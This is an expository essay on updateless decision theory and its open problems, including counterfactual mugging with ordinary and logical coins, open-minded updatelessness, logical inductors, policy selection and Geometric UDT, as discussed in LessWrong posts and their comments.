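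An agent is *closed-minded* if it ignores the new possibility and keeps to its old plan. This makes it consistent over time, but it may be following a plan that it would never have chosen if it had known more. The plan may even prescribe an action that turns out to be impossible. An agent is *open-minded* if it constructs the prior it now thinks it should have had at the outset, and follows the policy that is best under that prior among those that fit what it has already done. This differs from updating because the agent adds a possibility to the prior without conditioning on what it has observed.

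Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two players each dare or swerve, and both crash if both dare. A predictor predicts Alice's policy and then moves before she does. A normal predictor swerves if Alice would respond to daring by daring, and dares if she would respond by swerving. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 in a crash. She plans to dare whatever the predictor does. Then the predictor dares anyway, and it occurs to her that some predictors are "crazy" and dare whatever her policy is.

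Let *c* be the probability of a crazy predictor in her revised prior. Always daring is worth −10*c*, because only the crazy type crashes into her. Swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1, so she should swerve if *c* exceeds 1/10. At *c* = 0.5, daring is worth −5, so she changes her plan and swerves. At *c* = 0.05, daring is worth −0.5, so she dares and crashes, even though the predictor in front of her must be crazy, since a normal one would have foreseen her daring and swerved. An agent that updated would swerve in both cases.

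Open-mindedness can make Alice exploitable. If her revised *c* would be above 1/10, a normal predictor can dare to make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues define a variant that stays closed-minded whenever revising would make it exploitable in this way, but they prefer the exploitable version. At *c* = 0.5, the unexploitable Alice accepts an expected loss of 5 to avoid a loss of 1.

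The comments on *Open-minded updatelessness* concentrate on this weakness. One reader objected that in ordinary Chicken any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. Another, who had written the original post on such races to commit, found reconstructing a prior "fishy". If all agents reason like this, each can gain by doing something outrageous that the others had not imagined, since they will then revise their priors and conform to it, and the race to commit first becomes a race to change what others are aware of. The reply was that agents can influence Alice this way only by making her aware of things she would have wanted to know about from the start. That is a fair answer if she gives the new possibility a sensible probability, but the proposal assumes she already has a method for choosing that probability.

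Nomega shows how much depends on that method. Suppose the agent gives equal prior probability to every kind of predictor it has heard of. Macé and colleagues use this rule in their example but call it unrealistic. Under this rule, anyone could reverse the agent's decision by inventing a suitable predictor. When the agent knows only of Omega, it pays. When someone mentions Nomega, each predictor gets probability 1/2, which puts Nomega above the 0.331 threshold, so the agent refuses. When someone then mentions Metanomega, each gets 1/3, and the agent pays again because paying is worth about $4,983 and refusing $3,333.

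Philosophers have proposed better rules. Under *reverse Bayesianism*, the agent should preserve the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities it already knew. Heads and tails would then stay equally likely after the agent hears of Nomega, but the rule doesn't specify a probability for Nomega. Anna Mahtani also gives counterexamples to the rule in which the discovery is itself evidence about the old possibilities. *Awareness revision and belief extension* tries to save the rule by having the agent settle which of its new propositions correspond to which old ones before assigning probabilities. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesianism can handle such discoveries without amendment. None of this work gives a figure for *p*.

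### Paying every week for the same toss

Demski's defence of open-minded updatelessness starts from the repeated mugging on a single coin. In his version Omega comes back every week forever, always about the same toss, so the cost on tails keeps growing:

| Visits | Paid on tails | Received on heads | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| 52 (one year) | $5,200 | $520,000 | $257,400 |
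| 520 (ten years) | $52,000 | $5,200,000 | $2,574,000 |
| 2,600 (fifty years) | $260,000 | $26,000,000 | $12,870,000 |

Demski assumes that the agent can afford the repeated payments and that it values later money slightly less, which keeps the totals finite. UDT treats the hundredth request like the first. Expected costs and gains grow at the same rate, so if one payment is worth making, any number of them is. Demski suspects that many readers who would happily pay in the first week will feel foolish by the hundredth, having given up $10,000 for a world that never came about.

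This appeal to intuition did not persuade everyone. One commenter found UDT's behaviour here acceptable. Another said the case resembles a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. A third asked why repetition should matter more than higher stakes, since the agent learns nothing new after the first week. Demski conceded that the example persuades mainly people who already partly agree.

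Demski puts more weight on a thought experiment he calls Lizard World. Suppose the agent's prior gave it an even chance of ending up on Earth or in a world of lizards who will pay it a reward *L* if its policy is the one an updating agent would follow. It ends up on Earth and meets Omega. Paying is worth 0.5 × $4,950 and refusing is worth 0.5*L*, so the agent refuses if *L* is above $4,950. Thirty years of evidence that it is on Earth would change neither figure, because both are calculated from the prior. UDT therefore pays Omega only if nothing like this in the prior outweighs Omega's offer. Demski finds that implausible, because an agent needs a broad prior to learn what world it is in, and a broad prior will contain many strange worlds.

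A commenter objected that updating agents have the same problem. Someone convinced from birth that an unseen god will reward people for not eating apples might never eat one. The commenter argued that the solution in both cases is a reasonable prior. Demski answered that an updating agent can at least lower the probability of such a god as evidence comes in, while for UDT only the initial weight matters. Another reader pointed out that lizards who reward updating might be balanced by others who punish it. Demski admitted that he had overstated the problem, though he doubted that everything would cancel.

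### Learning slowly

Demski's *Eventual Learning* condition would limit the damage. At each time, the agent follows UDT from the beliefs it would have after updating only on what it had observed up to some earlier time. That earlier time moves forward without limit, so the agent eventually updates on each observation but stays updateless about recent ones.

Suppose the delay is ten weeks. In the repeated mugging, the agent learns in the first week that the coin landed tails, and this enters its prior in the eleventh. It pays ten times, loses $1,000, and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the latest toss is always too recent to have entered the prior, so the agent keeps paying and gains $4,950 a week on average. In Lizard World, the agent's prior would eventually include the fact that it is on Earth, and it would then pay Omega.

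Another way is to keep UDT and restrict the prior so that the agent meets a condition Demski calls *Learning-UDT*. The agent must eventually act as UDT would recommend from each of the belief states that updating would have taken it through. The endless mugging makes this impossible, because the agent should always pay according to its beliefs before the toss but never pay according to its beliefs after the first week. The prior would have to exclude such endless links between branches, and whether anyone can construct a suitable one is an open problem.

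Demski has an imaginary critic raise the main objection to both ideas. The critic says that an agent with a ten-week delay is dynamically inconsistent. Over fifty years it turns down 2,590 requests, which from before the toss looks like giving up $12,820,500, so it would want to remove the delay if it could. The critic also says that an agent whose prior excludes endless links, when nothing in reality forbids them, is deluding itself, and that UDT departs from what looks best in the actual branch only when it has a good reason. Demski replies that a reason according to the prior isn't always a good reason. When we set up a decision problem, we assume that the prior describes the situation correctly, but people are still working out which prior they endorse, and they shouldn't bind themselves to their first attempt before they finish.

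He also doubts that UDT agents would choose not to modify themselves, since nobody has proved it. A commenter thought the claim was probably false, because a later decision can be correlated with facts that an earlier decision to bind oneself is not. Demski replied that any such proof will need assumptions, and that it seemed natural to him to assume this kind of case doesn't arise.

A similar argument took place in the comments on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it responds to news as its past self would have wished. Soto agreed, but said that the past self must still decide which news its later actions may depend on, and that this choice will vary with its prior. Letting actions depend on more information allows better responses but also gives other agents more to exploit.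 A defender of open-mindedness replied that an agent aware of a specific danger in revising its plans can take that danger into account, and that assuming revision does harm without knowing of such a danger would be arbitrary.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's 2024 essay also suggests treating the possible worlds as parties to a bargain. In a toy version, the agent starts with $500, Omega will visit five times about the same coin toss, and the agent maximises the product of its final wealth if the coin lands heads and its final wealth if it lands tails.

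| Times the agent pays | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops. UDT with a fair coin would pay all five times. An agent that maximises expected dollars stops partway only if it is indifferent to each further payment, which happens when it gives heads a probability of exactly 1/101. The bargain therefore amounts to replacing the coin's actual probability of 0.5 with 1/101. Demski calls the analysis hand-wavy and says a real bargain would be hard to reach in this problem, since the agent in the tails branch only loses and the agent in the heads branch has nothing to offer in return.

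Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) turns the idea into a definite proposal. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and takes as its default the policy that an updating agent would follow. It then looks for the policy with the largest product of gains over that default, one gain for each hypothesis. The example is a machine that thinks people are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows and will soon be able to find out which. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Suppose that, under each hypothesis, what the machine would do in the other world counts equally. Then the expected value is 100 for always making rainbows, 90 for always making puppies, and 95 for finding out what people value and making that. A machine using plain UDT therefore makes rainbows even after learning that people value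 puppies. One using geometric UDT does not, because under the puppy hypothesis a policy of always making rainbows is worth nothing, while the default is worth 90.

One reader replied that always making rainbows is the right answer, since by assumption which world is real doesn't matter under either hypothesis. Demski accepted this if the even odds describe what people want, but not if they describe uncertainty about what people want. The proposal also has technical faults. If two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes, no policy produces a gain under both, so the product can never rise above zero. A reader also noticed that two losses multiply to a positive number, so the formula needs a rule against policies that produce a loss under both hypotheses.

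This approach's recommendation in Nesov's problem depends on how the agent divides its prior. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying would gain the heads hypothesis $10,000 and cost the tails hypothesis $100, compared with the default of refusing. There is therefore no deal, and the agent refuses. If both outcomes belong to a single hypothesis, "Omega is running its game", that hypothesis gains $4,950 on average from paying, so the agent pays. In *Coherent Care*, Demski says that the approach becomes ordinary UDT if the prior is not divided, and that the agent updates on everything if the division is fine enough.

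Lizard World remains a problem even with heads and tails together. The lizards reward the default policy, so the lizard hypothesis would lose its *L* if the agent paid Omega. Under the product rule, one losing hypothesis is enough to block the deal, however improbable it is. For priors that contain many conflicting hypotheses, Demski suggests that a policy might need the support of only a "winning coalition" of them. The agent would then have to decide which hypotheses to leave out before using any evidence about which world it is in.

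## When the coin is an unknown mathematical fact

Another version of Counterfactual Mugging replaces the coin toss with a distant digit of π that the agent has not worked out. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been even. Decision theorists call such a digit a *logical coin*. The agent's uncertainty about it is logical, because the digit is already determined and the agent lacks only the time or computing power to find it.

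The agent has no reason to favour either parity, so it gives each a probability of 0.5, and the expected value of paying is again $4,950. But unlike a coin that landed tails, an even digit could not have turned out otherwise, so an agent that pays gives up $100 for a self in a world that was never possible.

### Why an agent might pay for an impossible world

In Wei Dai's variant, the agent must fix its decision algorithm before it can compute the digit, but can compute it by the time Omega asks for payment. Cousin_it described the difficulty in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012). Beforehand, the agent wants an algorithm that pays despite a proof that the digit is even. Once the algorithm has that proof, paying Omega seems no more reasonable than paying $100 because 2 + 2 = 4.

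Cousin_it argues for paying by imagining an AI that has to write a program P to face Omega in its place. The AI cannot compute the digit, but P can, and the AI keeps whatever P wins. The AI only has to decide whether P pays if asked. Making P pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, and an AI that bets on unknown digits at all will accept. It therefore wants P to pay, even if the digit becomes obvious to P. If the AI is going to face Omega itself, it has the same reason to want its later self to pay.

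An updateless agent would then need a *logical prior*, a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it keeps using even after proving some of the statements false. Cousin_it found this startling and asked whether an agent could avoid it.

One reader saw no reason to treat uncertainty about mathematical facts differently from uncertainty about ordinary facts. Suppose a safe contains a note about some ordinary fact, and its combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Someone who can open the safe as soon as they solve the problem is ignorant of the answer and the ordinary fact in much the same way.

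Another reader thought the difference mattered. In UDT, the agent learns from an observation where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds, and it scores its policies across the whole collection. A proof about π changes the collection by showing that some of those worlds did not belong there. The score of every policy may therefore change as the agent reasons, and UDT has no rule for weighing the earlier scores against the later ones. This reader tentatively concluded that the agent should not pay.

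The agent also needs to know how Omega chose the digit. Suppose the digit is even with probability *s*. Paying is then worth $10,000(1 − *s*) − $100*s*, which is positive as long as *s* is below about 0.99, so a moderate bias doesn't change the decision. But an Omega that deliberately searches for even digits will take money from everyone who agrees to pay. Omega could rule this out by tossing an ordinary coin to decide whether it asks for money when the digit is even or when it is odd. The reader who suggested this would then pay even if the digit were as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, because the uncertainty comes from the toss.

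### Thinking one's way out of the deal

With an ordinary coin, a UDT agent can use Omega's announcement only to look up what its policy prescribes. It cannot ignore a mathematical fact as easily, because it needs mathematics to evaluate its policies. If it computes the digit along the way and finds that it is even, it will give the odd branch no weight before it has observed anything.

We can follow this step by step. Suppose the agent has a quick but unreliable program that reports the parity correctly two times in three, with independent errors. Each report of "even" halves the odds that the digit is odd. Suppose also that the agent judges its policies by its latest probability, and that Omega's prediction concerns an agent that has seen the same reports:

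| Reports of "even" so far | Probability that the digit is odd | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | $4,950 |
| 1 | 1/3 | $3,267 |
| 3 | 1/9 | $1,022 |
| 5 | 1/33 | $206 |
| 6 | 1/65 | $55 |
| 7 | 1/129 | −$22 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −$90 |

The answer flips at the seventh report, when the probability falls below 1/101. An agent that computes until it is practically certain before it answers will refuse whenever the digit is even. Omega can foresee this and will pay nothing on an odd digit, so the agent expects $0 instead of the $4,950 it would have expected had it agreed to pay before computing.

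Thinking as little as possible isn't safe either. Demski describes a mugging that depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime, and asks how many of the known shortcuts for recognising primes the agent should use. Suppose the number is around 10¹⁰⁰, and Omega pays if it is prime and asks for money if it is not. About 1 in 230 numbers of that size is prime. An agent that knows only this values paying at −$56 and refuses. If it also notices that the last digit is 3, it can rule out divisibility by 2 and 5. The probability then rises to about 1 in 92, paying is worth about $10, and the agent pays. If it then adds up the digits and finds that the number is divisible by 3, it refuses again.

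If the agent had thought even less, it might not understand what Omega is offering. Demski wants it to be ignorant enough of the relevant mathematics to pay, but not so ignorant of the problem's structure that it acts randomly. He sees no clear line between the two.

### Probabilities for statements not yet proved

Under ordinary probability theory, an agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of everything that follows from them, including every digit of π. To give a claim about a digit a probability of 0.5, the agent needs a different standard for good beliefs.

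*Logical Induction* offers a standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, based on an imaginary stock market. Each day, a reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for shares in mathematical statements. A share is worth $1 if its statement is true, so its price serves as a probability. Computer programs that run reasonably fast trade at these prices. The reasoner meets the standard if no such program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

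Suppose the reasoner kept pricing statements of the form "this digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents, for more and more distant digits. If about one digit in ten is a 7, a program that kept selling shares in these statements would make 10 cents on each on average, and its profits would grow without limit. A *logical inductor*, a reasoner that meets the standard, must therefore learn to price them at about 10 cents as long as the digits remain hard to predict. By the same reasoning, it should price "this digit of π is even" at about 50 cents.

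The standard is a weaker form of a traditional argument for the laws of probability, which is that a rational agent should not accept bets that together guarantee a loss. A logical inductor may accept some bad bets, but a fast program cannot exploit it forever. This allows its beliefs to be inconsistent while it is still computing. However, Demski points out in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) that the theory guarantees essentially nothing about the quality of a logical inductor's early beliefs.

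### Letting an early stage choose the policy

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, uses the same logical inductor in two stages. An agent with time for *n* steps first runs the inductor for a much smaller number, *f*(*n*), and uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for the remaining steps and follows the policy. If *f*(*n*) is the natural logarithm of *n*, for instance, an agent with a million steps chooses its policy after about 14.

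A policy here is a program that takes the agent's later beliefs as input and returns an action. The agent can therefore use its later knowledge wherever its early stage decided that it should. The early stage might choose the policy "compute the answer and bet on it" in one problem and "pay Omega no matter what you find out about the digit" in another.

In Counterfactual Mugging, this method eventually leads the agent to pay if the early stage cannot compute the digit, because paying still looks better than refusing at that stage. If the early stage can compute the digit, the agent refuses. A function *f* that grows more slowly makes the agent pay in more cases, but the agent also takes longer to arrive at sensible policies. Demski considers this a real trade-off, because an agent that pays on easier digits has to take wilder possibilities seriously. He calls policy selection a dirty trick,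 since everything depends on *f* and the method gives no guidance on how to choose it.

Two commenters on his post tried to remove the arbitrariness. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the beginning and decide immediately how to respond. Demski answered that the earliest beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise a mugging. Years later, Richard Ngo suggested adding an even earlier stage, *f*(*f*(*n*)), to decide how the early stage chooses the policy. Martín Soto, who had worked on the problem with Demski, replied that they had tried something similar. Adding stages gives more protection against learning too much, but it leaves more decisions to a stage at which the agent knows very little, and someone still has to decide how fast *f* should grow.

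Demski also described a problem, Troll Bridge, that he thought policy selection would fail to solve for any *f* that kept growing. Staying put is worth 5 and crossing a bridge safely is worth 10. The agent occasionally picks a policy at random in order to learn, and if it crosses because of such a random choice, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. If the agent could prove that crossing gives 0, it would cross only by random choice, and the bridge would blow up. A proof that crossing gives 0 would therefore make that statement true. The agent can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that crossing gives 0. It then refuses to cross a bridge that would have been safe.

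The early stage will eventually find this argument, however slowly *f* grows. Demski said he had not checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano, another commenter, did not believe it.

### Knowing that the digit is hard

An agent that stops thinking early must also know that the digit lies beyond what it has already thought about. A proof-based version of the problem shows how hard this can be. The agent can search only for short proofs, while Omega can search for medium-length ones, which are long enough to simulate the agent completely. Any proof of the digit's parity is longer still. The agent adds up the payoffs for the two parities and picks the action for which it can prove the higher total.

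The agent can prove that paying gives $10,000 − $100 = $9,900. Refusing would give more only if Omega rewarded the agent anyway, for a total of $10,000. To reward it, Omega would need a medium-length proof that the agent pays if the digit is even. But if the agent refuses, Omega can also prove that the agent refuses. Together these proofs would show that the digit is odd, contrary to the assumption that no medium-length proof settles the parity. The agent therefore finds no proof that refusing gives more, so it pays.

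The participant who worked this out considered it a hollow success, since the agent pays only because it cannot determine what would happen if it refused. We know that the digit is hard, but the agent cannot rule out that it has a medium-length proof, in which case Omega could reward agents that refuse.

Someone suggested in reply that a logical inductor could do better, because it might guess from experience that a digit is hard even if it can't prove it. The participant agreed that this might work. The agent could then spend a small, fixed amount of time choosing a successor program and let the successor act. But this is policy selection again, and the time may be too short for the agent to choose well.

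In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski traces the trouble to UDT itself, which tells the agent not to update even though thinking for longer is a kind of updating. Ideally, the agent's early beliefs would already allow for everything later thought might reveal, so that a policy chosen early would respond well to each result. Demski says nobody has found beliefs like this. He still thinks agents should be updateless about ordinary facts and says this doesn't seem to make sense for mathematical ones, but he is uncomfortable treating the two so differently. He suggests that an agent might learn to be updateless where this helps, instead of relying on a fixed prior.

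### Updating on whatever Omega holds fixed

A more promising rule is to update on everything that would be the same in Omega's imagined case before choosing a policy. Suppose Omega pays $2 if a hidden bit is 1 and asks for $1 if it is 0. Paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. Before choosing, the agent may look at another bit, which matches the hidden one 75% of the time.

If the visible bit is 1, paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If it is 0, paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25, so the agent should refuse. An agent that looks and then decides expects half of $1.25, or about $0.63, which is more than it gets by always paying. This works only if the visible bit is the same in the case Omega imagines as in reality. If Omega changes both bits together, the agent does better to choose its policy before it looks.

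We can usually decide which facts to hold fixed for an ordinary coin, as with the prices on the marble market, but for a digit of π the rule requires us to say which parts of mathematics would stay the same if the digit were different.

### What Omega has to imagine

One reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* denied that the problem was well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even. But a careful agent could not have verified this, because it would have found that the digit was odd. Cousin_it agreed and said that stating the problem now looked about as hard as solving it.

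A possible repair is to compare proof lengths. If the digit is odd, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both true in classical logic because their shared premise is false. Omega could use whichever statement has the shorter proof. If an agent simply pays when asked, the first statement can be proved directly from its program, whereas proving the second requires computing the digit, so Omega would count the agent as a payer.

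This may fail if the digit's parity has a proof so short that the agent cannot arrange a shorter one showing that it pays. One answer was that such a digit is not really a logical coin, because an agent that could already tell its parity would have had no reason to agree to the deal.

A later criticism goes further, using a kind of logical inductor that starts without any theorems. *Universal Inductors* defines it as a computable sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of 0s and 1s. Given a long enough stretch of π in binary, a sufficiently advanced reasoner of this kind will be nearly certain of a distant digit. Suppose the reward is $2 and the price is $1. The reasoner adopts a policy of paying if the real digit is the rewarded one, because it does not expect to be asked, but if the real digit is the other one, it adopts a policy of refusing and keeps its dollar.

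To prevent the reasoner from profiting in this way, Omega would have to imagine it calculating the wrong digit. But the reasoner may calculate the digit by many methods, each connected to other parts of mathematics, and Omega would have to falsify more and more of them to keep the counterfactual consistent. If Omega alters only the calculations it recognises, the outcome may depend on details of the reasoner that have nothing to do with its choices.

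Suppose the digit is the rewarded one, and Omega considers two reasoners. The first calculates the digit in a disguised way that Omega misses. When Omega imagines a world where the digit is different, this reasoner still gets the right answer, so it thinks a policy of paying costs nothing, and it pays. The second uses calculations that Omega recognises and alters, so in the imagined world it believes the false digit and refuses to pay. Omega then rewards the first reasoner and gives the second nothing, although in reality both know the digit and would choose by the same rule.

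The critic concludes that the problem is unfair because Omega rewards the agent's way of thinking instead of its actions. On this view, the agent aims to influence the calculation Omega performs and does not need to care about impossible worlds.

Two replies limit this conclusion. First, the problem was meant to concern digits that the agent cannot work out in advance, so a reasoner that already knows the digit faces a different problem. Second, the game can be set up without any false mathematics. Suppose nobody can learn anything about the digit today, but everyone will be able to compute it tomorrow. Today, Omega estimates the probability *p* that the agent will pay $1 if the digit is one for which Omega asks for payment. Tomorrow, if the digit is one for which Omega gives a reward, Omega pays $10 with probability *p*. Otherwise, Omega asks for $1, and the agent may pay or refuse.

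If Omega is accurate, always paying has an expected value today of 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50, and refusing has an expected value of $0. Omega makes an ordinary prediction under uncertainty and never has to imagine that an odd digit is even. So the charge of unfairness applies to a mugging with a mathematical coin only when Omega predicts in certain ways. An agent that updates on the digit tomorrow will still refuse to pay.

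### Bargaining before the digit is known

Dai's original version was about bargaining. One AI wants only paperclips, another wants only staples, and a digit of π decides which of them gets to choose what to make. The chosen AI can make either 10¹⁰ of the item it wants or 10²⁰ of the item the other wants. Before they compute the digit, each AI expects 0.5 × 10¹⁰ items it values if whichever is chosen will make its own item. If they agree that the chosen AI will make the other's item, each expects 0.5 × 10²⁰, which is ten billion times as many. Once they have computed the digit, the chosen AI has nothing left to gain by keeping the agreement.

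Each AI must still judge whether the other would have kept the agreement if the digit had been different. A description of Omega's game has to include an answer to this kind of question, but Dai's description doesn't, because working out the answer is part of the two AIs' task.

Soto thinks bargaining is where such problems would matter in practice. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), he expects that almost nobody will ever meet Omega, but argues that conflicts between agents that reason about each other often have the same structure.

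In the game of Chicken with the payoffs used earlier, daring against someone who swerves gives 0, swerving against someone who dares gives −1, and a crash gives −10. Suppose each player can commit to daring before finding out what the other will do, and each thinks there is a 95% chance that the other will then swerve. Committing has an expected value of 0.05 × −10 = −0.5, which is better than the −1 from swerving. If both players reason this way, both commit and they crash.

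The players could avoid the crash by learning more about each other before they decide. But a player who will swerve on learning that the other has committed invites the other to commit first. Even thinking about the other player's incentives provides such information, so a player may want to commit before thinking any further. Demski described this as a race to make the most uninformed decision. Each UDT agent wants to understand how the others will respond to its policy, but also to settle that policy before they settle theirs.

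Soto argues that more intelligent agents may find it harder to coordinate, since each also becomes better at outwitting the others. He compares the task to beating a copy of oneself at Go, which doesn't get easier as one gets better at the game.

### Updating on computations but not on observations

A commenter under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* proposed that the agent update on everything it computes but remain updateless about everything it observes. It would pay Omega after an ordinary coin toss but refuse once it had calculated the digit of π. It would never have a reason to avoid clear thinking, which should also stop the race to commit. The commenter accepted that such an agent would lose some good deals, though it might recover a few by building another agent that pays, much as EDT agents can sign contracts.

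Soto objected that mathematical and empirical knowledge are not sharply distinct, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine. Another participant replied that observations select among consistent worlds, so even unlimited computing power would not tell us which one is ours, whereas a mathematical question has only one possible answer. This difference seems real, but it doesn't always tell us whether to count a piece of learning as empirical or mathematical. Reading the digit in a printed table is an observation, while calculating the same digit is a computation, so the rule could require an agent to pay in the first case and refuse in the second.

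Soto put more weight on other agents, which might not follow the rule and might exploit those that do. The proposal to build another agent that pays also has a weakness, because the agent would have to decide on this before it had thought about much else and so might make a bad commitment. The commenter replied that the proposal was not meant as a complete solution, and preferred giving up some value to accepting what follows from being updateless about logic.

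### Practical algorithms and worst cases

UDT1.01, a ten-part LessWrong series from 2024, tries to turn UDT into something a computer could run. It begins with the number of policies, all of which an agent using UDT1.1 must compare. Suppose an agent receives one of two observations at each of five steps and responds with one of two actions. There are 31 histories after which it might have to act, and therefore 2³¹ policies, or about two billion. With ten steps, there are 2¹⁰²³, a number with 308 digits.

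The series argues that no method can do well in every environment, because for any policy we can invent a world that rewards exactly that policy and punishes every other. Theorists who write down a prior and ask for the best policy have already put a huge amount of information about the environment into the prior, without explaining where it came from. The series therefore restricts the kinds of environment and looks for policies that the agent can improve step by step, even if it never finds the best one. This makes the demand for foresight easier to meet, but it gives up some coordination between branches.

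When the coin is a mathematical fact, the series distinguishes observations that the agent planned for from those it did not. The agent can plan its response to Omega's request in advance. It has no planned response to the results of the long calculations that form its prior, because it gets them while still working out the plan. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)* reports that, under certain assumptions, logical inductors come to rate thinking longer before a decision as better. Waiting lets the agent adapt its choice to unexpected results, which a rigid early plan does not allow.

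The post adds that all the interesting philosophy is in those assumptions. If Omega predicts the agent accurately, deciding before computing the digit is worth $4,950, and deciding afterwards is worth $0. An assumption under which waiting is always at least as good must therefore exclude this case. The result explains why thinking longer usually helps, but it doesn't settle what to do when a predictor makes thinking longer costly.

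Infra-Bayesian decision theory replaces the single prior with a set of probability distributions. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value under whichever distribution in the set is worst for that policy. The UDT1.01 series notes that planning for the worst case resembles playing against an opponent that can react to the agent's policy, and that problems like Omega's tend to arise in such games.

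In one infra-Bayesian model of bargaining, two very similar agents in a symmetric game converge on the best outcome that treats them equally, so they cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. With three or more players this can fail, because some players may form groups that exclude the others. These results bear on Soto's worry about coordination, but they don't settle how long an agent should compute a digit before it answers Omega.

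### Dai's puzzles and the state of the question

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai wrote that he was not sure UDT was even on the right track. He thought its supporters might have interested more philosophers by presenting it as a source of new problems instead of a clear advance. He now saw many open problems in decision theory, which once had one major one, the choice between CDT and EDT in Newcomb's problem.

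Several of Dai's puzzles bear on the mathematical coin. UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code and reason mathematically about how its decisions relate to those of others. Humans cannot do this, and he asks how they should reason about such relations. He also asks whether to use conditionals or counterfactuals when reasoning about logical facts, a question that came up earlier for the agent's own choice and arises again for the digit.

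Other problems concern values and groups of agents. An agent whose values refer to itself or its own position may not want to keep those values if it can modify itself, and UDT avoids this problem only by assumption. UDT also treats different ways of reasoning about one's own existence as different preferences, but does not explain where these preferences come from.

A further puzzle is that a few CDT agents can do better than the many UDT agents around them. Suppose strangers meet in pairs, and each can take $1,000 or leave it so that the other gets $1,000,000. Say 95% are UDT agents, who leave the money, and 5% are CDT agents, who always take it. If nobody can tell which is which, a UDT agent expects $950,000 and a CDT agent expects $951,000.

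Soto and Demski tried to use logical inductors to formalise being updateless about logic. According to Soto, the work only strengthened the case that agents face a basic trade-off between learning and keeping their strategic position. It also left what the agent should update on as a free parameter.

Demski's Eventual Learning condition (2024) is structured much like his 2017 policy selection, with a delay in updating in place of the function *f*. An agent that applied it to mathematics would pay on digits it had only recently worked out and refuse on those it had known for longer than the delay. Under his Geometric UDT (2025), the agent would pay if odd and even belonged to the same hypothesis and refuse if they belonged to separate ones, as with heads and tails. Neither proposal derives the length of the delay or the division of the prior from anything more basic.
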